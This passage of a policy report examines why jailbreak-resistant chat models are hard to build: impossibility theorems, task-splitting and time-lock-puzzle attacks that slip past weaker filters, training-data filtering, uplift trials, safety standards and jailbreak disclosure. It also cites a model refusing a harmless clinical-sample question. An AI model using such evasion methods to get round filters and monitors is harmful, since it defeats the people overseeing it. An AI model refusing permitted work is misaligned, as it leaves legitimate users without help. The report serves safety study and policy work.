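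P₋ is a badly behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before the user has typed anything. Training can make α tiny, but the user's text changes the balance:

new odds of P₋ = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(text) / P₊(text)]

If the bad source is far more likely than the good one to produce a certain text, that text shifts the model towards the bad source. The theorem assumes that the two sources keep differing by at least a fixed amount, β, with every further sentence. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by about e^β on average, so the odds grow exponentially with the length of the text. Wolf and colleagues conclude that there is always a text of about

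(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/d) + log 4] sentences

that makes the model misbehave. More exactly, they score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the text brings the model's expected score to within d of the highest score that the bad source ever gets.

For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With d = 0.1, the formula gives a length of only two to seven sentences. Making the bad source a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences, even at β = 5. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B, the theory predicted that behaviour would change after about three sentences, which was close to the observed result.

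Some common defences only increase the amount of text an attacker needs. Standing instructions that tell the model to behave well increase it in proportion to the length of the instructions. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and pull it back towards good behaviour, so the attacker has to write more in total. If the provider generates 1,000 answers and shows only the best behaved, the length given by the formula grows by log(1,000)/β, which is less than one and a half sentences.

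#### Where real products differ

The theorem assumes that the bad source exists and stays bad whatever text comes before. Wolf and colleagues present this as one way to model a chat system and leave it to others to test how well it fits. They could not extract the bad source from a real model, so they used a copy of the model retrained to behave badly.

Their measurements also concern attitudes, such as agreeableness and hostility to immigrants, which any fluent model can express. Working instructions for a weapon require knowledge as well as fluency. They also require many correct sentences, while the theorem guarantees only that the model's next sentence will be bad.

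The theorem also covers only the model. A classifier can block a prompt before the model receives it, and a company can ban the person who sent it. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting message length could protect a model in theory, but a limit of a few sentences would make most products useless.

Within its assumptions, the theorem gives a good reason not to treat a very low rate of harmful answers as safety. The remedy it implies is to bring α to zero by making sure the model never acquires the dangerous ability.

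### The same words from different people

Some harmful requests are worded exactly like harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chat model the same question about the weak points of a company's server, and 999 of them maintain servers while one wants to break in. A safeguard that receives only the text has to treat all 1,000 alike. If it cuts the attacker's chance of an answer to 1%, it does the same to everyone else, and about 989 of the 999 maintainers get no help. A more intelligent safeguard would do no better, because nothing in the text distinguishes the attacker from the others.

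The information missing from the text may exist elsewhere, for example in a verified identity or in the user's other messages. Checks on these will sometimes fail, but they turn a problem that no one could solve from the text alone into one that banks and laboratories already handle, though imperfectly.

#### Splitting a task into innocent parts

Even when a complete request would be plainly harmful, its parts may not be. Glukhov and colleagues use ransomware as an example. Its individual functions can be benign, so a user could request them in separate conversations and assemble the program alone. In their notation,

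w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where w is the forbidden whole, the e's are permitted parts and S is the structure that joins them. A filter that judges one conversation at a time has no way to know that e₃ belongs to w. It could block e₃ for everybody, but then it would also block people who are writing ordinary software.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge the weakness in this argument, which is that the user has to know S. Anyone could assemble a weapon manual from letters supplied by a model, but they would already need to know what to write, so the model would have given them no help. The more finely an attacker divides a task, the more expertise they must supply and the less the model helps. Splitting therefore helps a competent programmer far more than a novice. It still worries defenders, because it may save a competent programmer months of work, and because a model may explain part of S in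 answer to another innocent-looking question.

#### What undecidability rules out

Glukhov and colleagues also give two mathematical arguments against filters that classify text by its meaning. One concerns a filter that checks only the model's answer. If a user can reverse a transformation of a text, such as a cipher, giving them the transformed text is as dangerous as giving them the original. The filter has no information about which transformations the user can reverse, so any harmless-looking answer might stand for a forbidden one. To never let a forbidden meaning through, the filter would have to block everything.

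This proof assumes that the model can carry out any such transformation without mistakes, which the models of 2023 could not do. It also assumes that the filter never sees the question. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result does not hold for a filter that considers both the question and the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

Their other argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. So no filter can recognise all malware without error. The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but checking what a program does is still very hard in practice.

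Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues more broadly that no robust set of guardrails exists. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that for any checker there are truths it cannot establish, and Vassilev adapts this result to hostile prompts.

Arguments of this kind rule out a checker that is always right, but they allow one that errs in only one direction. A filter could block every program that it cannot verify as harmless. It would never pass malware, but it would also block an enormous amount of good software. The theorems make some mixture of missed attacks and over-refusal unavoidable, but the developer can choose the mixture.

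### What a weaker filter can miss

Companies screen their traffic with programs that are much cheaper to run than the main model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether such a filter could always recognise a harmful prompt, and proved that it could not. Their proof hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is a calculation that its author can complete quickly but that takes everyone else a long time. One standard puzzle is to find

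r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 33. Someone who does not know the factors of 33 starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder at each step, and arrives at 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can use a classical theorem to replace the exponent, 1,024, with 4, and gets 2⁴ = 16 almost at once. With very large primes and a very large t, the author still finishes quickly. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers do not help, because each step needs the result of the one before.

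In the proof, the attacker encodes the puzzle and the locked instruction in a prompt that looks innocent. The main model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

The result assumes that the puzzle has no shortcut, which cryptographers widely accept but have not proved. A bigger limitation is that Ball and colleagues prove only that *some* model has this weakness. They design one that looks for hidden puzzles in its input and obeys what it finds, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016 thieves stole over $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum network that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

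Several defences also fall outside the theorem. It covers filters that cannot inspect the model's internals, but an activation probe reads those internals as the model runs and may detect the instruction once the model has decoded it. An output filter can still catch a harmful answer written in plain language. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, but it covers answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

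A company could also use a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would cost as much as the model, and that the company would have to make sure the filter itself was trustworthy. These are serious drawbacks, but they do not make the approach impossible.

#### Two theorems about smoothness

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They proved that no such program can at once leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every result safe.

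In a simplified case, each prompt has a danger score from 0 to 1 and counts as safe if the score is below 0.5. Prompts that score 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 must all pass unchanged. Since similar prompts get similar treatment, an unsafe prompt that scores exactly 0.5 must pass unchanged too.

A prompt on the borderline may do little harm, so Bhatt and colleagues add a stronger result. It shows that a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts gets through, assuming that danger rises steeply near the border. They checked the theory with the proof assistant Lean, so the mathematics is sound, but it is uncertain how well the assumptions describe real products. The researchers list many safeguards that their theorem does not cover, including four that commercial products use: safety training, output filters, human review and any classifier that simply rejects a prompt.

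*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) presents a related theorem about the model's own weights. Under its assumptions, no single setting of the weights can exactly satisfy two different requirements, one for safety and one for usefulness. The proof relies on the fact that a very smooth function's values in one small region determine its values everywhere else. However, such a function can still come arbitrarily close to two different targets in two separate regions, so the theorem does not rule out a model that meets both requirements almost exactly, which would be good enough for a developer.

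### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker needs to succeed only once, can learn from each refusal and can keep trying. But persistence guarantees success only if the chance of success per attempt does not shrink too quickly. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on the first attempt, and the company learns enough from each failure to halve the chance on the next one. The chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts, is then at most

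1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

Companies learn from attacks and can ban the attackers. But attackers can practise on a downloaded model, where no company can watch them, and move to the commercial product only when they have something promising. They can also wait for a new version with new weaknesses. No mathematical result determines which side learns faster, so this part of the argument depends on how much each side invests.

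Glukhov and colleagues conclude from their impossibility results that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, in which nobody expects a perfect filter and organisations use access controls and monitoring to limit the damage. The GAO similarly warns that safeguards need continuous development and significant resources, and observes that developers' incentives favour performance over security.

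### Removing the dangerous knowledge

The arguments so far concern a model that could give harmful help if an attacker found the right input. Developers can try to prevent this by removing dangerous material from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 6.9-billion-parameter language models that they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

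They first searched the training documents for a list of terms related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. In a less strict version, they used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that had matched the list. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

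The filtered models did no better than random guessing on one test of knowledge related to biological weapons, which did not let them compare the possible answers. Filtering did not harm their general abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as many as models with the best protections added after training.

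That is a large improvement, but the retraining took only about 17 hours on two AI chips, and an attacker could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing time. Their data came from a project that cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous data might be harder to assemble.

#### Better filtering at larger scale

Removing whole documents from training data also discards harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have measurable dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

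The method worked better as the models grew. An unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computation used for the largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, to predict medical text equally well. Removing whole documents worked less well, since an unfiltered model would then need about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology, but none in other subjects.

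The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse. After the same refusal training, models trained without the medical tokens declined medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily distinguish subjects it was trained on from subjects it was not.

#### What removal cannot do

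A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding training that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects made the models resist this attack. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues add that a user who can find the right text may not gain much from the model.

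Removal also seems to work only for precise knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no specialised facts to be abusive or agree to a bad request, so there is no particular set of documents to remove. Wolf and colleagues' argument therefore still largely holds for harms such as bullying and hate speech. It is weakest for biological and chemical weapons, where the necessary knowledge is rare and technical.

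The largest drawback of removing dangerous knowledge from a model is that this knowledge is often useful. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that harmful and harmless knowledge in fields such as virology share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect. A model trained on too little virology to help a terrorist may also be unable to help a vaccine researcher. The paper proposes that developers keep the dangerous sentences but mark them with a special token during training, then teach the model to use that knowledge only when the token is present. Public users would never have access to the token. Trusted users could still use the knowledge, but it would remain in the weights, where a jailbreak might reach it.

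O'Brien and colleagues suggest a different arrangement for commercial products. A company could leave the knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database that the model could access only for trusted users. An anonymous attacker could not extract the knowledge from the model, because the model would not contain it.

Both filtering studies used models far smaller than today's commercial ones, and neither tested whether a much more capable model could infer the missing facts from the science left in its training data. If it could, developers would have to filter out far more, and the model would be less useful.

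### Which conclusion survives

No developer has proved that a general-purpose chat model is safe against every determined user, and skilled testers keep finding ways past the guardrails.

The claim that no model can be safe against every determined user holds only for models that have dangerous knowledge, answer questions that serve both good and bad ends, and cannot verify who is asking. Such a model will help some people who mean harm. They may not need a jailbreak, since an honest-looking question can be enough. Better interpretation of the text will not prevent this, because a harmful user and a legitimate one can send the same question.

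A developer can give up any of those conditions by leaving the knowledge out of the model, refusing a whole field, or serving only people it has vetted. Anthropic took the second approach when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Such choices make a product less useful to some people, and nobody can yet prove that a block on a real neural network never fails. But the published theorems do not show that safety against one specific harm is impossible, or that achieving it would make the rest of the product worthless.

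FAR.AI calls weak security "a choice, not a limit of technology". Its reason, given in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. This is a claim about the gap between the weakest products and the strongest. FAR.AI does not say that the strongest are safe against everyone, and it warns that a model with no universal jailbreak in its tests "is not certified secure".

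Read that way, FAR.AI's view is compatible with the impossibility arguments, but it restricts what companies can use those arguments to excuse. Any theoretical limits on Grok 4.5 apply equally to Claude Fable 5, so they cannot explain why the same set of random attacks produced universal jailbreaks for one model but not the other.

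## How much resistance is enough

Nobody has shown that any general-purpose chat model is safe against every determined user, so developers and governments have to decide how much resistance is enough. The answer depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how many of them get past the safeguards, and how much the model then helps them.

### How partial protection prevents harm

Safeguards that a skilled attacker can beat still stop many other people. Some never try, because they expect a refusal or don't want to lose their account. Others try a few times and lose interest. Those who persist spend time and money that they could have put into the attack itself, and each suspicious message gives the company another chance to notice them.

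Attackers who need more help are more likely to be detected. In its 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic assumed that someone using a model to develop a weapon of mass destruction would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If each request carries a 5% chance of a permanent ban, someone who needs three answers has an 86% chance of getting them all, while someone who needs 40 has a 13% chance.

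Organised groups are harder to deter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chat models.

### An illustrative calculation

These effects fit into a simple formula:

expected extra attacks = attackers × chance of getting past the safeguards × uplift

Uplift here means the chance of carrying out an attack with the model's help, minus the chance without it.

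The middle factor depends on persistence. Let s be the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards, and c the chance that a failed attempt is the attacker's last, because they give up or the company catches them. Every attempt ends in success, in failure and departure, or in another try, so

chance of getting past = s / [s + (1 − s) × c]

All the numbers in the table are invented. In the starting case, 100 people a year want to carry out a certain kind of attack, s is 5% and c is 10%. The model's help raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%, an uplift of two percentage points. Each later row changes one thing.

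| What changes | Attackers | Chance of getting past | Uplift | Expected extra attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 34.5% | 2 points | 0.69 |
| No safeguards at all | 100 | 100% | 2 points | 2.00 |
| Half the attackers never try | 50 | 34.5% | 2 points | 0.34 |
| An attempt works 1% of the time, not 5% | 100 | 9.2% | 2 points | 0.18 |
| Half of failures are final, not a tenth | 100 | 9.5% | 2 points | 0.19 |
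| A more capable model | 100 | 34.5% | 10 points | 3.4 |

The starting safeguards let through a third of the people who attack them but prevent about two-thirds of the extra attacks. Catching attackers sooner helps almost as much as making the model five times harder to jailbreak, so a company with mediocre refusal training can partly compensate by monitoring accounts well.

The last row shows why a fixed level of resistance can become inadequate. If uplift rises from two points to ten, the chance of getting past the safeguards has to fall from 34.5% to 6.9% to keep the expected number of attacks at 0.69.

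In reality, the factors affect one another. A more capable model may attract more attackers, and the people who get past its safeguards are probably more skilled than average. The formula also counts all attacks equally, so comparing a scam with a biological attack would require adding a severity factor.

### What a jailbreak is worth to an attacker

If uplift is zero, the formula gives zero extra attacks even when everyone gets past the safeguards. But a jailbreak that works only a tenth of the time could be very dangerous if it supplies a step the attacker could not have worked out alone.

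Studies often report uplift as a ratio, which can mislead. Tripling an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3% adds two successful attacks for every 100 attackers who get the help, but tripling it from 0.01% to 0.03% adds only one for every 5,000.

People disagree about how much current models help attackers when the information they provide is already public. After its covert tests, the GAO argued that assembling public facts into a plan within hours makes a difference in itself, and that AI fills gaps in the knowledge of less skilled people. Others argue that a model adds little risk by repeating facts anyone can find online, especially when the hard part of an attack is practical work.

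#### The laboratory trial

The best evidence for the second view comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading chat models. The models ran without safety classifiers, so that half was much like attackers who had already got past them.

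Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without models to 2.6 times that rate.

The participants with models did better on most intermediate measures. They succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the internet group) and about six days sooner on average. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate from all the tasks together that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range includes no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

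A later analysis gives a reason to expect more from newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports work by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND on the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original coding suggested that 56 people with models had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded in the lab. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded.

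Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the poor result, which had seemed to be due to a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This makes greater uplift plausible, but only another laboratory trial could measure it.

#### Tasks on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when the work involved no laboratory. Their 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems for up to 13 hours. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Despite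 the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

The two studies are compatible because planning an experiment and carrying it out take different skills. Zhang and colleagues' result supports the GAO's claim that a model can do more with public facts than a search engine can. Hong and colleagues' result shows that a novice with a much better plan may still be unable to do the work. Lack of practical skill doesn't prevent attacks that require little of it, such as writing a fraudulent message. The argument that jailbreaks are tolerable because the information is already public is therefore stronger in some fields than in others.

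The time saved may also increase the number of attackers. Someone who would abandon a plan after three weeks of reading might pursue it if a model produced the plan in an afternoon. Neither study measured this effect.

### When attackers can choose another model

The calculation so far assumes that attackers use only one product. Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one model could "shop around" for another that will help. If switching is easy, the capable model with the weakest guardrails determines how well everyone is protected.

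Suppose everyone who fails to get past model A's safeguards moves to model B, where 80% succeed. Model A starts with the safeguards in the table's starting case. Its developer then makes it five times harder to jailbreak, so the chance of getting past its safeguards falls from 34.5% to 9.2%. Without model B, this would cut the expected number of extra attacks by 73%. If B gives the same uplift as A, the expected number falls only from 1.74 to 1.64, or 6%.

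Strong safeguards help much more on a model that has no equal. If model B gives attackers only a quarter of the uplift that model A does, the same improvement to A's safeguards cuts total uplift by 43%, because attackers blocked on A get less help when they switch to B. The company with the most capable model therefore has the most to gain from protecting it, but the benefit shrinks as rivals catch up.

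Refusals can hurt honest users even when they don't hinder attackers. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, compared models on a legitimate question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek's open-weight model wrote a complete answer for five cents. An expert colleague graded that answer 85% and the previous Claude version's answer 75%. The comparison used only one question, which was harmless, and one grader. But if people can get an equally good answer to a dangerous question elsewhere, refusing to answer it mainly inconveniences those who would have used the answer well.

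#### What a temporary lead can buy

According to CyberScoop, in June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand expected advanced AI hacking abilities to become widely available within the year, despite companies' efforts to restrict them. If the agencies are right, one developer's safeguards delay attackers by months.

A delay of months can be valuable if defenders use it. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to its Mythos-class models before releasing them more widely, and these organisations used that access to find exposed systems and strengthen their defences. Once a security team has fixed a flaw, a jailbreak that helps someone exploit it is of little use. Biology offers fewer such fixes, because defenders can't protect the public from a new virus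 with a software update.

In the example with two equally capable models, halving the 80% chance at model B cuts the total by 30%, five times the reduction from improving model A. A minimum standard for every company could therefore prevent more harm than further progress by the leader. The standard would not cover open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

### What the proposed standards would accept

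#### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI has proposed such a floor. Under version 1.0 of its Minimal Standard, no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks on its list should reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. According to Timm and colleagues, a model that fails this standard has safeguards below the current state of the art.

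Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol meet this standard in FAR.AI's tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not. FAR.AI can publish its judgement but cannot keep a product off the market.

The floor is simple to check, but it leaves large gaps. Version 1.0 omits adaptive attacks, and under FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, a model could pass even if the best jailbreak worked on 70% of requests. The floor also covers only harmful answers, so a product that refused every chemistry question would meet it in chemistry, no matter how many students and chemists it turned away.

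The standard is based on what other companies have achieved rather than on an estimate of uplift, so a company can't easily claim that it's unrealistic. But even if every developer met it, the standard could be too low for an exceptionally capable model.

#### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from a research organisation that studies AI policy, deals with several of these gaps. It makes seven recommendations:

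- The first two ask companies to report results on shared tests, separately for each category of biological risk and with false-positive rates on harmless requests. Companies would also report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model remains afterwards.
- The third asks for a separate judgement on each major version of the product.
- The fourth and fifth ask companies to state in advance how safeguards will become stricter as uplift increases, and to explain how they reassess them after new findings.
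- The last two call for trusted access for vetted researchers, with extra oversight wherever a company relaxes the model's restrictions.

Under these rules, a company could not rely on one good score for a model. It would have to report how many harmless questions the safeguards blocked, and it could not use results from its app as evidence that an API with weaker protection is safe.

The recommendations do not yet define how much resistance is enough. GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine the results and show which kinds of attacker a product can withstand, but evaluators would still have to develop these levels, and somebody would then have to decide which one a given model needs.

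#### The companies' own commitments

At present, companies mostly decide for themselves how much resistance is enough. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At the higher "Critical" level, the requirement also applies during development. A group of OpenAI leaders advises on which safeguards are necessary.

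The framework does not define "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would meet the requirement. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026.

Anthropic's 2025 standard required the company to be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic interpreted this as placing "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes by which AI could help someone obtain and use a weapon of mass destruction. Under that wording, the standard can be met even if an attack succeeds after great effort, but Anthropic decides which obstacles are significant.

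Anthropic's first safety policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for regular risk reports and includes procedures for outside review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

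Competition can weaken such promises. OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). The weakest-model argument partly supports this policy, because a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. But if every company followed the same rule, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the standards differ. It passes FAR.AI's tests, but the UK AI Security Institute repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests. OpenAI released the model even though it expected that others exist. GovAI's recommendations cover only biological misuse, but the same approach in cybersecurity would require OpenAI to report how hard those jailbreaks were to find and how many legitimate requests the safeguards block.

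Governments have begun to help decide how much resistance is enough. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework that explains how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. According to GovAI, the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, the European Union and New York. When doubts arose about Fable 5's safeguards in June, US officials had no settled procedure for judging them and improvised, as SecureBio describes.

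### Reporting and fixing jailbreaks

Any of these judgements can become outdated when someone finds a new jailbreak. In the table, 9.2% of attackers get past the strengthened model's safeguards. If a jailbreak that always works is public for 30 days before the company blocks it, and attackers arrive evenly through the year, an attacker's average chance of success over the year rises to 16.6%, which would increase the year's expected harm by about 80%.

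Companies can usually block a jailbreak once they know about it, but Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety research programme, and Gleave leads FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks, so they have direct experience of the problem and an interest in better treatment for people who do this work.

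As of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first gain admission to the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

Google instead relies on feedback buttons in its products for jailbreak reports, because it considers jailbreaks a long-term problem that requires work across several disciplines. Users can complain about an answer with these buttons but can't explain how they got it. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automatic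 reply.

Legal risk may discourage companies from answering. A written record that a developer knew about a danger could help people who later sue it for negligence. Researchers face legal risk too, since looking for harmful answers breaks the companies' terms of use.

The non-disclosure agreements serve a purpose, because a jailbreak published before the company has blocked it could help an attacker. But the agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic have no time limit, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. They also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. If that company isn't warned, an attacker could use the jailbreak on its model.

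The companies also grade the reports, often by unpublished rules. A company that advertises how well its model resists attacks by outside testers has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor, and a researcher who disagrees has nobody to appeal to.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids some of these problems. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement and can tell other affected companies. They can also publish the finding once Anthropic has agreed to the timing, but Anthropic does not pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the US government's action against Fable 5, and they want the same terms for biological and chemical jailbreaks.

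They also propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard and warn every affected company at once. Researchers could publish after a limited period, and the clearing house would disclose how long each company took to fix its models. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre, but it can only work if AI companies choose to respond.
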